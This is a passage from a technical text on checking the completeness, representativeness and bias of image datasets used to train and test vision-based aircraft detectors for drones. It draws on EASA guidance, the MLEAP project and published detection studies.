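| Geometric | no part of the ODD far from an image | differences between categories |

### Edges and corners

Developers pay special attention to the limits of the ODD. EASA defines an edge case as a situation that is rare on one operating parameter and a corner case as one that is rare on at least two. Kaakai and colleagues instead define an edge case as one with a parameter at its highest or lowest permitted value, and a corner case as one where the limits meet. A helicopter at the maximum distance is an edge case under the second definition but not the first, because every approaching aircraft passes through that distance.

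Random sampling seldom reaches the corners, where every parameter is at its minimum or maximum. Cappi and colleagues use six approach parameters, which gives 2<sup>6</sup>, or 64, corners. If a program draws each value uniformly and independently, the chance that all six lie in the outer tenth of their ranges is 0.1<sup>6</sup>, or one in a million. The team's plot of aircraft positions appears to cover the approach well, but it shows only three of the six dimensions. Developers who want corner cases have to generate them deliberately, but there are only 64 per runway.

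### Conditions that nobody listed

All these measures start from a list, which includes only the conditions that someone thought of. ISO 34503, the international standard for the ODDs of automated cars, allows for this by distinguishing the ODD from the real conditions that a vehicle may meet. Cappi and colleagues describe those real conditions as impossible to specify in full. A set of images can therefore cover 100% of an ODD that omits something dangerous. We can judge how serious this problem is for the drone by considering three cases: a paraglider, a dirty lens and wildfire smoke.

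The draft omits paragliders. A paraglider flies low and slowly, usually without a transmitter, and consists of a curved fabric wing with a person hanging well below it, so a detector trained on aeroplanes may miss it. Kaakai and colleagues give a similar example, in which designers cap the take-off speed at Mach 0.4 and later discover that heavy cargo aircraft exceed it. The omission is easy to fix once someone notices it, because a sixth intruder type adds only 35 value pairs to the 700. Nothing in the images would have prompted anyone to look for it, but a review by people who fly in the area probably would.

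Pairwise coverage may still miss the danger from a dirty lens, even though the list includes that condition. Dust on a lens is too close to be in focus, so it softens part of the image instead of forming a sharp spot. This may do little harm when the sun is behind the camera, but when the sun is in front, the film scatters light across the image and can hide an aircraft against woodland. The danger depends on three listed values occurring together (a film of dust, sun in front and woodland behind the aircraft). It also depends on the thickness of the film, which the single value "film of dust" does not record.

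Smoke is the hardest of the three because it appears to be covered already. On a smoky day the visibility may be 8 km, well within the table, and every other parameter may have a permitted value too, so a completeness check would count a smoky image as moderate haze. But smoke drifts in plumes with visible edges, turns the light orange and does not follow the formula for even haze. Kaakai and colleagues call such data a novelty, meaning that it fits the ODD as written but would fall outside if the ODD had at least one more parameter.

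Measuring properties of the images themselves can reveal conditions that nobody thought to list. If the operational design domain (ODD) includes a range for colour balance, smoke will push images outside that range even if the ODD does not mention fire. Similarly, a dusty lens will lower the contrast in the same part of every image. These measurements cover many causes at once, but they do not help with a paraglider, which changes only a few pixels.

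Deriving the ODD from recordings also brings in any recorded conditions that experts forgot. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the method leaves out valid conditions missing from the recordings and keeps unsafe ones that appear in them. For example, an ODD derived from the Casia trials would contain only desert.

EASA's report surveys corner cases and includes a classification from research on self-driving cars that helps in searching for omissions. Its five levels run roughly from the easiest cases to detect to the hardest. The first covers wrong pixel values, such as those caused by glare or dirt. The second covers changes to the appearance of the whole scene but not its meaning, as in smoke. The third covers unknown objects, such as the paraglider, and the fourth covers familiar objects in unusual places or numbers, such as ten gliders circling together. The fifth covers cases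 that need a sequence of images to recognise, such as a helicopter that keeps disappearing behind trees. A team that goes through all five levels will find more gaps than one that thinks only about weather, though it can never show that it has found them all.

### What MLEAP found

The largest public attempt to assess completeness in practice is MLEAP, the project behind EASA's report. Airbus Protect, the French measurement laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis ran it from May 2022 to May 2024 with €1.475 million of EU money. In slides from July 2024, EASA (2024) reported that the team had found more than 80 methods for assessing completeness and representativeness and had chosen about 20 of them to test.

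The team's aviation images showed dents and lightning damage on aircraft skins, not air traffic. The task resembles drone collision avoidance in one respect, since the network has to draw boxes around marks that vary in appearance. The training set had 3,659 images for dents but only 28 for lightning strikes, and the test set had only three for lightning strikes.

In one method, principal component analysis, the team reduced each marked area to two numbers that preserved as much of the variation as possible, then plotted the results. They expected good data to form an evenly filled cloud. The points for lightning strikes were thinly scattered. This could mean either that lightning damage varies enormously and the images covered little of it, or that it varies little and the images represented it badly. A plot of drone images would be ambiguous in the same way, because it would show only the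 images that exist.

The team then added altered copies of existing images, a technique called augmentation. The plot became denser, which the team read as a gain in completeness, but the points also covered a smaller area, which counted against representativeness. The team separately checked which neurons responded to the test images. The pattern was the same with and without the altered copies, and the team concluded that the network was not learning from them. A denser plot is therefore poor evidence of completeness on its own, because brightening or blurring existing images can add points without adding new types of aircraft.

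Cleanlab, a ready-made tool, was useful for basic checks of the dent training images, flagging 284 as blurry and 143 as near duplicates. It also flagged three boxes as probably wrong, but inspection showed that all three boxes were correct. The team gave this result little weight because it had to run the tool on images that the network had already trained on.

Dividing data into classes can easily give a misleading picture of completeness, as happened with the non-image data in the collision-avoidance tables of ACAS Xu. The team divided the distance between two aircraft into four risk classes and gave the data the top score for containing all four. Its own count then showed that one class, 1,001 to 2,000 feet, contained none of the 94 million entries. The team blamed its arbitrary choice of classes and recommended that experts on the application define them.

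The method closest to pairwise coverage searches for maximum uncovered patterns, the broadest combinations of values with too few examples. If a drone data set had no helicopters in snow, the search would report that single gap instead of the thousands of narrower gaps it contains. EASA's slides recommend the method for data with few categories, and the team tested it mostly on simple practice data. The method suits the eight labelled parameters of the drone ODD better than raw pixels.

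None of the methods measured completeness directly. In *MLEAP*, the summary of the project, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues recommend using the ODD to specify the images before collection and the trained network's errors to find gaps afterwards. For approval, EASA's report proposes, as a modest first step, that developers document how they assessed completeness and why they chose that method, and that experts judge whether their reasoning is sound.

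Most of the difficulty in this result came from trying to infer coverage from pixels, which the drone's developers can avoid by recording the conditions of every image. Counting the 700 value pairs is then trivial, and the work is in making the records. Satellite positioning on both aircraft gives the distance and aspect, and the time and place give the sun's position. Someone still has to label the background, the haze and the state of the lens.

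### Filling gaps with synthetic images

Some conditions are too dangerous or too rare to film. The Casia trials avoided the head-on view, which matters most for a slow drone. A simulator can render that view in any weather. It can also change one condition while keeping the rest fixed, which nobody can do in real flight. The labels are precise because the aircraft's position is known exactly. Cappi and colleagues calculated the positions of the four runway corners automatically in their simulated images, whereas someone had to mark them by hand in real footage.

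Synthetic images need stronger proof of realism when they are used for testing than when they are used for training. Poor synthetic training images may waste effort or make the detector worse, but a test with real images can reveal that. Synthetic test images have no such check, so finding 98% of simulated paragliders is evidence about real ones only if the simulation resembles them in the ways that affect the network's output.

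Cappi and colleagues found some differences between their real and synthetic images. Real runways tended to appear towards the bottom right of the image, apparently because of where the cameras were mounted in the cockpits. Parts of the cockpit also sometimes hid a corner of the runway, which never happened in the synthetic images. Cappi and colleagues required a comparison between the two sources before anyone accepts synthetic images, but left that comparison for future work. MLEAP excluded synthetic data from its scope. Neither project therefore measured how well a detector's performance on synthetic images predicts its performance on real ones.

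The difference probably matters more for aircraft than for runways. Most of the runways in Cappi and colleagues' data set occupied a box of more than 25 by 25 pixels, large enough for a person to recognise. The appearance of an aircraft three pixels wide depends almost entirely on effects that simulators tend to simplify: lens blur, sensor noise, light scattered by haze and image compression.

The most direct way to measure the difference between synthetic and real images is to compare matched pairs. A team flies real encounters, records the positions of both aircraft, the camera settings and the weather, and has the simulator redraw each image. It then runs the same detector on both versions. Suppose the detector finds the aircraft in 92% of the synthetic images and 81% of the real ones. As a first correction, the team can subtract 11 points from the synthetic detection rate, but it also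 has to compare the pairs one by one, because the detector can miss the aircraft in different pairs even when the averages are similar. If the gap is 5 points in clear air and 25 in haze, the team can't use the same correction for both.

Two easier checks can expose a bad simulator. The team can compare the spread of contrast, blur and noise around the aircraft in the real and synthetic images. It can also train a second network to tell the two sets apart. A success rate close to 50%, no better than guessing, is encouraging. A high rate is harder to interpret, because the network may have picked up a difference that does not affect detection, such as the texture of distant grass.

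Developers want synthetic images mainly for conditions where they have no real ones, so they have no matched pairs to test them with. The evidence for synthetic images is therefore strongest in conditions that fall between those already measured. If the gap between real and synthetic images is small at visibilities of 20 km and 5 km, synthetic images at 10 km are a reasonable substitute for real ones. Head-on views require slightly more extrapolation, which a team can support by filming aircraft that fly towards the camera but pass safely above it. Wildfire smoke requires much more, since a simulator tested only in even haze has not been tested on plumes. Until someone films aircraft through real smoke, it is safer to exclude smoke from the operational design domain (ODD) and keep the drone on the ground when there is a fire nearby.

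## Representativeness: whether the images occur in the right proportions

A test set that contains every relevant condition can still give a misleading result if the proportions are wrong. Suppose a detector finds 95% of intruders against the sky, 80% against terrain and 40% in glare. On the drone's routes, 60% of intruders appear against the sky, 30% against terrain and 10% in glare, so the detector will find 85% of them. If the test set is 80% sky, 19% terrain and 1% glare, the developer will measure a detection rate of 91.6%. The measured miss rate is 8.4%, little more than half the true rate of 15%.

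A dataset is representative if conditions occur in it in the proportions specified for the operational design domain (ODD). In its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), EASA adds that the samples must be independent of one another. Ten successive frames of one aircraft are not independent, so they provide much less information than ten frames from separate encounters.

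Completeness and representativeness can conflict. A set with one image for each of the 390,625 combinations in the drone ODD would be complete but badly unrepresentative, because a glider in winter snow, seen through a scratched lens, would be as common as a light aeroplane on a clear day. A set of 5,000 images drawn at random from the true distribution would be representative, but it would have a 61% chance of containing no example of a condition that occurs in one in 10,000 images.

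*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen et al., 2026) proposes checking the proportions first, then the combinations, and starting again if either falls short. Repeating the checks matters more than their order. Adding images never removes a combination the set already covers, but it usually changes the proportions, so developers have to check the proportions again at the end.

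### Which data sets need the right proportions

*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) lists as an open question which of the training, validation and test sets should be representative. The *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (2021) requires data with the same proportions as in operation for evaluating performance, which is done on the test set. EASA wants developers to pay attention to representativeness in all three sets.

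The case for requiring the right proportions is strongest for the test set, since its proportions directly affect the measured average. A developer can partly repair a skewed test set by weighting the images. In the example, counting each sky image 0.75 times, each terrain image 1.58 times and each glare image 10 times brings the average back to 85%. This works only if the few glare images are typical of glare.

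The validation set matters because developers use it to choose the confidence threshold. For example, a simple network might judge only whether a tile contains an aircraft, and be trained on tiles of which half do. In flight, an image with one intruder might have it in one tile out of 54. If a confidence of 0.7 meant a 70% probability of an aircraft on the training tiles, and tiles with and without aircraft each look the same in flight as in training, it means a probability of only about 4% in flight. A developer who sets the threshold on validation images with realistic proportions will notice the many false alarms.

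Strictly matching operational proportions is harder to justify for the training set. A network may learn little about glare if it appears in 1% or even 10% of the training images, so a developer may reasonably include a higher proportion than the drone will encounter. The data requirements can allow this by specifying a separate distribution for the training set, with a written reason for the difference.

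### Where the target comes from

Checking proportions requires a target distribution, which gives the share of each value of an operating parameter. Stefani and colleagues rank the possible sources in order of preference: representative real-world records, results from a representative simulation, an assumption based on physics, and expert knowledge or an existing standard. If none is available, developers should mark the parameter as undefined and investigate further. They should always document the source and their reasoning.

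A developer can calculate a good target for the position of the sun from the places, dates and hours of the drone's planned flights. The target depends heavily on where and when the operator flies, so the same set of images could be representative for one operator but not for another. The midwinter sun never climbs above 15 degrees in London but reaches about 26 degrees in Madrid. The EASA and Daedalean system was meant to fly from one hour after sunrise to one hour before sunset. That limit excludes the lowest sun in June, but on a winter day in London the sun is low throughout the permitted hours.

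Weather stations have years of visibility records, but the developer has to select the hours when the drone would fly. Terrain maps help determine whether an intruder appears against sky or ground, which depends on the camera's height, the intruder's height and the hills behind the intruder. This calculation requires already knowing where intruders fly.

The developer also has to decide whether to measure proportions by flight time, images or encounters. Flight time is a poor choice because no intruder is in view for most of it. Counting images gives slow encounters too much influence. An aircraft closing at 170 knots takes 29 seconds to come from 3,000 m to 500 m, while a balloon that the drone approaches at 50 knots takes 97 seconds. At a fixed frame rate, the balloon encounter produces 3.4 times as many images, although each is a single encounter in which the drone must avoid a collision.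 The developer can avoid this imbalance by counting encounters and taking the same number of images from each.

### Aircraft that leave no record

The best traffic records come from ADS-B broadcasts, which show how often light aeroplanes and helicopters pass a power line, at what height and in which direction. These records omit non-cooperative aircraft, which do not broadcast their position and are the main reason for fitting a camera. A target distribution built from ADS-B data would therefore contain too few gliders, balloons and crop dusters, and a training set could match it perfectly without being representative.

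A developer cannot assume that aircraft without transmitters, which are missing from the recordings, fly like the recorded ones. A crop duster works low over fields and turns repeatedly, and a glider circles in rising air. Ground radar can record aircraft without transmitters, but hills hide low flights from it, and an echo seldom identifies the type of aircraft. Staged test flights do not show the real proportions either, because the developer chooses the intruder, the place and the hour.

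The remaining sources are interviews with local pilots, flying clubs' logbooks and the judgement of people who know the area. A developer can learn from them that gliders are common near a ridge on summer afternoons, but can hardly determine whether gliders make up 5% or 15% of encounters. EASA calls the lack of reliable information about distributions one of the major difficulties in assessing data.

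A sensible response is to use a range instead of a single figure. In the opening example, suppose the developer knows only that glare affects between 5% and 15% of intruders, and that the rest divide two to one between sky and terrain. The detector finds 90% of intruders outside glare and 40% in it, so its overall detection rate lies between 82.5% and 87.5%. The unknown share would make no difference if the detector did equally well in every condition, so uncertainty about the traffic matters most when its performance varies widely between conditions.

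### Measuring the mismatch

The traditional way to compare data with a target is the chi-squared test, one of the methods EASA suggests for simple operating parameters. The developer divides the parameter's range into *k* bins. If bin *i* has a target share *p<sub>i</sub>* and contains *O<sub>i</sub>* of the *n* images, then

χ² = Σ (*O<sub>i</sub>* − *np<sub>i</sub>*)² / (*np<sub>i</sub>*)

Even images sampled at random from the target distribution will differ from it somewhat. With three bins, χ² exceeds 5.99 only 5% of the time if the images come from the target distribution, so a larger value counts as a failure. The test is unreliable if any bin's expected count, *np<sub>i</sub>*, is below about five.

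The second measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. With *q<sub>i</sub>* as the share of bin *i* in the data, it is

*D* = Σ *p<sub>i</sub>* ln(*p<sub>i</sub>*/*q<sub>i</sub>*)

It is zero when the two distributions match, and it grows fastest when the data contain very little of something that the target contains a lot of. The third measure, Cramér's V, removes the effect of sample size from χ²:

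*V* = √(χ²/*n*) = √(Σ (*q<sub>i</sub>* − *p<sub>i</sub>*)² / *p<sub>i</sub>*)

For the test set in the opening example, the calculation runs as follows.

| Condition | Target share | Data share | Contribution to *D* | Contribution to *V*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 60% | 80% | −0.1726 | 0.0667 |
| Terrain | 30% | 19% | 0.1370 | 0.0403 |
| Glare | 10% | 1% | 0.2303 | 0.0810 |
| Total | | | 0.1947 | 0.1880 |

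The divergence is about 0.19 and V, the square root of 0.188, is about 0.43. EASA sets no limits for either, so Stefani and colleagues proposed their own:

| Verdict | Divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | under 0.05 | under 0.10 |
| Good | 0.05–0.15 | 0.10–0.20 |
| Moderate | 0.15–0.30 | 0.20–0.30 |
| Poor | 0.30–0.50 | 0.30–0.40 |
| Fail | 0.50 or more | 0.40 or more |

The same test set is "moderate" by one measure and a "fail" by the other, mainly because the two scales set their limits at different degrees of mismatch. For small mismatches the divergence is roughly *V*²/2, so a *V* of 0.40, where "fail" begins, corresponds to a divergence of about 0.08, which is "good". Stefani and colleagues adapted the limits for *V* from conventions in behavioural science and describe both scales as engineering guidance. Neither scale reflects how much harm a mismatch would do in flight.

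Smaller choices also affect the verdict. Swapping target and data in the divergence formula gives 0.12, which is "good". An empty bin makes the divergence infinite, so Stefani and colleagues replace its share of zero with one in a million. If the test set lost its last few glare images and had 20% terrain instead, V would hardly change, from 0.43 to 0.45, but the divergence would jump from 0.19 to 1.10. With a replacement value of one in a thousand, the divergence would be 0.41, which is "poor" instead of "fail". A developer could pick whichever combination gives the best result. EASA recommends setting the requirements for a method before choosing it, to avoid justifying the data after the fact.

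### Tests on bearings and simulated encounters

EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* describes a joint study with Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, from April 2023. The study's neural network estimated how much longer a mechanical bearing would last, for use in maintenance on the ground. According to Stefani and colleagues, the ForMuLA team compared the durations of different phases of flight with bell-shaped target distributions written into the ODD. The team relied mainly on the chi-squared test and also tried three others. Some data failed even though their plots looked like the target. Changing the significance level, the 5% in the example above, could reverse a result, but the change had to be justified. Small or empty bins also made the tests less reliable.

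The ForMuLA data set was small, and the comparison covered only one simple feature. Stefani and colleagues used 1.97 million rows of simulated data from two experimental collision-avoidance systems, one advising turns and the other climbs and descents. Each row recorded the geometry of an encounter, such as the intruder's distance and bearing, and the data included no images. The simulations began about 55 seconds before closest approach, and the aircraft started its avoidance manoeuvre at about 30 seconds. The team had run the simulations for earlier studies unrelated to representativeness.

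The chi-squared test was too sensitive for this much data. The team tried it on the time to closest approach, which is almost perfectly uniform because the simulator recorded each encounter at a steady rate. The data should have passed, but they failed by many orders of magnitude with every number of bins, because χ² grows in proportion to the number of images. In the drone example, a set with 60.5% sky, 29.5% terrain and 10% glare would have a negligible half-point difference from the target, and V would be only 0.011, but the set would fail once it had more than about 48,000 images.

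Sample size is probably only part of the explanation. The test assumes independent samples, but many of the simulated rows record successive moments of the same encounter. Drone video would have the same problem, so a test that treated each frame as an independent sample would greatly overstate the evidence in either direction.

The team therefore used the other two measures and obtained these results:

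| Parameter | Assumed target | Bins filled | Divergence | Published V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | bell curve | 89.65% | 1.04 (fail) | 0.17 (good) |
| Own climb or descent rate | bell curve | 64.35% | 1.55 (fail) | 0.24 (moderate) |
| Time to closest approach, vertical system | uniform | 100% | 0.0002 (excellent) | 0.0013 (excellent) |
| Distance | uniform | 100% | 0.024 (excellent) | 0.021 (excellent) |
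| Bearing | uniform | 99.41% | 1.12 (fail) | 0.28 (moderate) |
| Relative heading | uniform | 95.29% | 1.16 (fail) | 0.56 (fail) |
| Intruder speed | uniform | 100% | 0.044 (excellent) | 0.020 (excellent) |
| Time to closest approach, horizontal system | uniform | 100% | 0.0019 (excellent) | 0.0060 (excellent) |

The data covered most of the range of relative altitudes, but in the wrong proportions. Nearly 90% of the bins contained at least one row, yet most rows lay within 500 feet of zero, while the assumed bell curve spread across 2,800 feet in either direction. Most of the divergence came from altitudes between a few hundred feet and about 2,000 feet, where there were far fewer rows than the bell curve required.

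The target may be wrong. Stefani and colleagues based their targets on expert knowledge and engineering assumptions, and they concede that realistic encounters cluster near small altitude differences. The simulated aircraft were on course for a near collision, so they could hardly have been far apart in altitude. A "fail" shows that the data don't match the target, and someone still has to find out which is wrong.

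The published values of V also need care, because they do not fit the formula in the same paper. For distance, a divergence of 0.0236 gives a V of about 0.22, ten times the published 0.0212. The horizontal system's time to closest approach shows the same tenfold gap. An extra division by √99 probably explains it, since the paper's discussion mentions dividing by the degrees of freedom, and 100 bins have 99. Without that division, V for relative altitude would be about 1.7, a clear "fail", and distance would drop from "excellent" to "moderate". The two measures would then agree about altitude. Most of their published disagreement probably comes from the scaling, although Stefani and colleagues attribute it to the effect of empty bins on the divergence.

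The team's final rule does not depend on this point for altitude. It requires data in every bin before anyone looks at the other measures, and at least one bin for relative altitude is empty. A single row currently counts as filling a bin, but the team intends to require a statistically based minimum instead.

### From pixels to a few numbers

None of these measures works directly on images. Sorting each of a tile's 786,432 numbers into only two bins, dark and bright, would give 2<sup>786,432</sup> combinations. Nobody can list which combinations correspond to realistic images, let alone what share of images should fall in each.

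Cima and colleagues therefore reduce each image to a few numbers, a step called projection, and compare the distributions of those numbers. If 30% of images should be dark and only 10% are, the set is not representative, whatever its other properties. But a set can pass this comparison and still be unrepresentative, because very different images can produce the same numbers. A thousand images taken over desert and a thousand taken over woodland could have the same spread of brightness, so a brightness check would pass a set that contained only one of the two terrains.

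The numbers can be explicit parameters, such as distance, sun height or a measured property of the image. Cima and colleagues suggest measuring brightness, contrast (the standard deviation of the grey levels) and entropy, which measures how irregular the pixel values are and is high for rich textures such as foliage. An average over the whole image is a poor measure of the surroundings of one small aircraft, so they also recommend measuring these properties in separate parts of the image.

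The developer must measure brightness and contrast before the software evens them out. Afterwards, every image has the same average brightness, so the data would match the target whatever the camera had recorded. The adjustment also does not restore lost detail, so a brightened image of a dark hillside may contain less information than one taken in good light.

People can understand explicit parameters and state a target for each, but someone has to think of the parameters first. EASA warns that they may be too shallow for images and gives backgrounds as an example, since no list could describe them all.

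Alternatively, a program can find the numbers. An autoencoder is a neural network whose first half compresses an image to a short code, perhaps a few dozen numbers, and whose second half rebuilds an approximation of the image from that code. Training reduces the difference between the original and rebuilt images, so the code keeps whatever matters most for the picture as a whole. Developers can use the remaining difference to measure how much the code has lost.

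This measure of loss can be badly misleading for distant aircraft. An intruder that covers eight pixels makes up 0.003% of the tile. The autoencoder could erase it but rebuild the sky and trees perfectly, and the average difference would still be almost zero. The code would then describe the background well but contain no information about the aircraft. Developers can reduce this problem by cropping a small area around each labelled aircraft and encoding it separately.

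It may also be hard to tell which learned codes correspond to possible images, or how often each should occur, as Cima and colleagues point out. For example, a developer cannot look up what share of images should have a seventeenth number above 0.4. The developer has to compare the codes with those of a reference set already known to be representative, and no such set is readily available for non-cooperative aircraft.

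EASA calls any such method a distribution discriminator and describes a general way to judge it. The method takes a data set and returns the probability that it comes from the right distribution. This probability should be high for suitable sets and low for unsuitable ones, and developers can test both requirements without labelling any aircraft. The choice of unsuitable sets largely determines how much the test proves. Telling photographs of kitchens from photographs of the sky is easy, but a useful method for the drone would have to detect that 1% of the images contain glare when the target is 10%.

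The MLEAP project found no method that directly measured either representativeness or completeness. EASA's report on the project lists more than fifteen factors that influence the two properties, and no method separated the effects of even a few of them.

### Matching one parameter at a time

Explicit parameters can each match their targets while their combination does not. Suppose 70% of intruders should appear against sky and 30% against terrain, and the sun should be low in 20% of images of each kind. If a developer films the low-sun images on evening flights along the coast and the terrain images around midday, the overall percentages can all be correct even though no image shows an intruder against terrain in low sun.

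| Condition | Target share | Data share |
|---|---|---|
| Sky, low sun | 14% | 20% |
| Sky, higher sun | 56% | 50% |
| Terrain, low sun | 6% | 0% |
| Terrain, higher sun | 24% | 30% |

The data contain 30% terrain and 20% low sun, as required, so both measures are zero for each parameter. Yet no image shows an aircraft against terrain in low sun, which may well be the hardest condition. Comparing the four combinations instead gives a V of 0.33 ("poor") and a divergence of 0.62 ("fail"). Pairwise coverage would also reveal the empty combination, but a single image would satisfy it, whereas the target is 6% of the images.

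Stefani and colleagues check each parameter separately, and their method does not cover the combined distribution. Extending it would be difficult because someone would have to justify each combination's share of the images, and the drone ODD has 700 pairs of values and 390,625 full combinations. Rare combinations also require very large data sets. For a combination that should make up one image in 100,000, a chi-squared test would need 500,000 independent images to reach the expected count of five.

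Multiplying the individual shares together can give the wrong proportion for a combination of conditions, because it assumes that the conditions are unrelated. Gliders fly mostly on days with good rising air, so multiplying would set the target too high for gliders in winter haze and too low for gliders against woodland on a clear summer afternoon.

Simulation offers a better way to obtain combined targets. A program can sample a flight from the operator's schedule, place the sun and hills correctly, add weather from the records for that hour and send an intruder across the route. After many thousands of simulated encounters, the developer can count how often low sun, terrain and haze occur together, without rendering any images. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Cofer (2023) similarly suggests that developers could assess completeness by describing training scenes in a scripting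 language and judging coverage by scenario instead of by pixel.

Such a simulation would show the sun and terrain accurately, and the weather almost as accurately, but the intruders' routes would come from ADS-B records for some aircraft and educated guesses for the rest. A developer can run the simulation several times with different assumptions about gliders, balloons and crop dusters, and collect extra images of any combination that has a large share in at least one run.

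## Bias: when a good average hides a weak condition

Suppose a detector finds 98% of intruders against the sky but only 60% against terrain. If 5% of the intruders in the test set appear against terrain, it scores 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 60% = 96.1%. On a route where 30% appear against terrain, it finds 86.6%, so its miss rate is more than three times the rate measured in the test. Weighting the test images to match the route would correct the average, but the average still wouldn't show that the detector misses two out of five aircraft against terrain.

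A detector is biased, as the term is used here, if it performs systematically worse in some part of the operational design domain (ODD). A poor result in a small group, such as three misses in five balloon images, can be due to chance, so a developer has to see the weakness again in new images before calling it bias.

### Other meanings of the word

Statisticians call an estimate biased if its errors do not average out to zero. A detector that places every intruder 10% too close is biased in that sense, even if it finds all types of aircraft equally well. Much writing on AI uses "bias" to mean unfair treatment of people. CEN/CLC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2023), a technical report, pays particular attention to systems that help people make decisions. Slides from ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, list "unfair bias avoidance" among ethical concerns, near privacy and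 the loss of human skills. A drone maker could pass an ethics review of that kind even if its detector could not detect gliders.

Bias also differs from unrepresentativeness because it is a property of the trained detector rather than of the images. In *AVOIDDS*, Smyers, Katz and colleagues (2023) used a flight simulator to render 72,000 images of intruder aircraft, split equally by aircraft type (three), cloud cover (six kinds) and US region (four). They trained a detector on 64,800 of the images and tested it on the rest. They scored it by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed aircraft and false alarms.

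The images contained exactly the prescribed share of each type, yet the detector scored 0.983 for the Boeing 737 and 0.750 for the Cessna Skyhawk, a light aeroplane. Smyers and colleagues think size is the likely reason. They had placed the airliners farther away to compensate, but a 737 is about three times as wide as a Skyhawk and was on average only 1.5 times as far from the camera.

The team also trained a second detector on just 6,944 images, all from around Palo Alto, before 3 pm and with little cloud. Its training data were badly skewed, but the damage was uneven:

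| Test region | Trained on all regions | Trained on Palo Alto only | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto, California | 0.900 | 0.865 | 0.035 |
| Oshkosh, Wisconsin | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.041 |
| Reno, Nevada | 0.865 | 0.719 | 0.146 |
| Boston, Massachusetts | 0.885 | 0.722 | 0.163 |

Having fewer training images probably explains part of every drop in score, including the one at Palo Alto. Reno, Boston and Oshkosh were all missing from the training images, but the score fell more than four times as much at Reno and Boston as at Palo Alto, and hardly more at Oshkosh than at Palo Alto. The score also fell further in clear weather, which the small set included, than under stratus, which it left out. The conditions missing from the training images are therefore a poor guide to where a detector will be weak.

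### Harder, or only rarer?

The detector in *AirTrack* (Ghosh, Patrikar and colleagues, 2022), which Kapoor's team later flew, was worse at finding aircraft against terrain than against the sky. Ghosh's team trained it on Amazon's public collection of 3.3 million labelled images from the air, in which 80% of the targets are above the horizon and 19% below. Without its extra filter for false alarms, the detector found 63% of the aircraft above the horizon and 38% of those below. About 94% of its detections were correct in both cases, so a developer who checked only that figure would have missed the weakness.

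Ghosh and colleagues blame the clutter of the ground, but the network may also have had too few distinct examples. A fifth of the 3.3 million images is more than 600,000, but these come from two-minute sequences at ten frames per second, so many are nearly identical. Kapoor and colleagues accept both kinds of explanation. They report that their system cannot hold a steady track when the background changes quickly, and that the network may have learned shortcuts from the distribution of its training data.

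Two other results suggest that better data could narrow the gap. *Below Horizon Aircraft Detection Using Deep Learning for Vision-Based Sense and Avoid* (2019) describes a system built specifically for aircraft below the horizon, which detected them at 1,560 m on average in ten head-on encounters. In the simulated images of Smyers and colleagues, half of the intruders were lower than the camera aircraft and half were higher. The scores differed modestly, at 0.847 for the lower intruders and 0.884 for the higher ones. Neither result is decisive, because ten encounters are very few and simulated ground may be plainer than real ground.

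A developer can separate the causes by training the same network several times, with more terrain images each time, and measuring the detection rate against terrain after each run. If the rate is still climbing, more images are worth collecting. If it levels off at 70%, the drone needs a better camera or a narrower ODD.

In the real flights by Kapoor and colleagues, the average hid such a weakness. The mean closest distance between the two aircraft was 60 m when the intruder was below the horizon and 59 m when it was above. Yet in every flight where the aircraft came too close, the intruder was below the horizon. A couple of very wide passes presumably raised the mean for that condition.

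### Convenient flights and hired aircraft

Much bias comes from convenience, because companies fly near their own airfield, during working hours and in decent weather. In the Amazon collection, 69% of the sequences have good visibility and 5% have poor visibility. Staged encounters need a hired aircraft, and the same one may appear in thousands of images, with the same paint and pilot. Ghosh and colleagues used a single model of helicopter, the Bell 407, as the intruder in their near-collision tests.

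A dataset can be varied in one respect and uniform in another. For *TartanAviation*, Patrikar, Dantas and colleagues (2024) collected 3.1 million images at airfields over many months to capture different seasons, weather and types of aircraft. But their cameras were on the ground inside the airport boundary, so flying aircraft appear mostly against the sky. Even the carefully balanced simulator images are all dated 1 January, so the sun in them is never higher than it gets in midwinter.

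### Labels from position broadcasts

Gariel and colleagues, at the company Xwing, collected images during flights and used software to place the first boxes from radar and the other aircraft's ADS-B broadcasts. People could then refine the boxes by hand. This saves a lot of work, but a small timing error can put a box in the wrong place. An aircraft crossing at 120 knots moves about 6 m in a tenth of a second. At 1,000 m, with the camera from the earlier example, that distance is 25 pixels, while an 8 m fuselage seen from the side is 33 pixels long. An aircraft flying straight at the camera hardly moves in the image, so uncorrected labels would be worst for crossing traffic.

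The more serious problem concerns aircraft that do not broadcast. If a glider appears in a training image and nobody labels it, the training program treats it as background and penalises the network for detecting it. The detector would then learn to ignore the non-cooperative aircraft that the camera is there to find. If the test set contains the same mistake, detecting the glider counts as a false alarm and missing it carries no penalty, so ignoring such aircraft would improve the detector's score. This is an inference from how the labelling method works. Gariel's team did not measure how many aircraft it left out, and the radar and manual checks may have caught some.

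Developers can reduce the risk by hiring gliders and fitting them with satellite loggers, which record their positions without broadcasting them. They can also have someone search a random sample of supposedly empty images.

Manual labels are also biased, because people and the network struggle with the same faint targets. This inflates the measured detection rate most in the conditions where the detector is weakest. Suppose 100 intruders appear against woodland, the labeller notices 80, and the detector finds 60, all of them among those 80. The measured detection rate is 75%, but the true rate is 60%.

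### Background as a shortcut

A network trained on cows in pastures may fail to recognise a cow on a beach because it has learned to rely on the grass. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) uses this well-known example and adds that categories with few examples are especially prone to such shortcuts. The paper is about recognition in general, but the same mechanism applies to aircraft.

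If most intruders in the training images appear against the sky, a smooth, bright background is evidence that a speck is an aircraft. A speck in front of trees is more often a bird or a gap between branches. The network can therefore reduce its training error by giving low confidence to every speck below the skyline. This is dangerous in a valley, where an intruder may appear against the hillside.

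Tiny targets probably make this worse because they have few features of their own. *You Only Look Omni Gradient Backpropagation for Moving Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025) argues that networks given weak cues tend to memorise simple patterns from the training data, though it also says the effect on such targets is largely unexplored.

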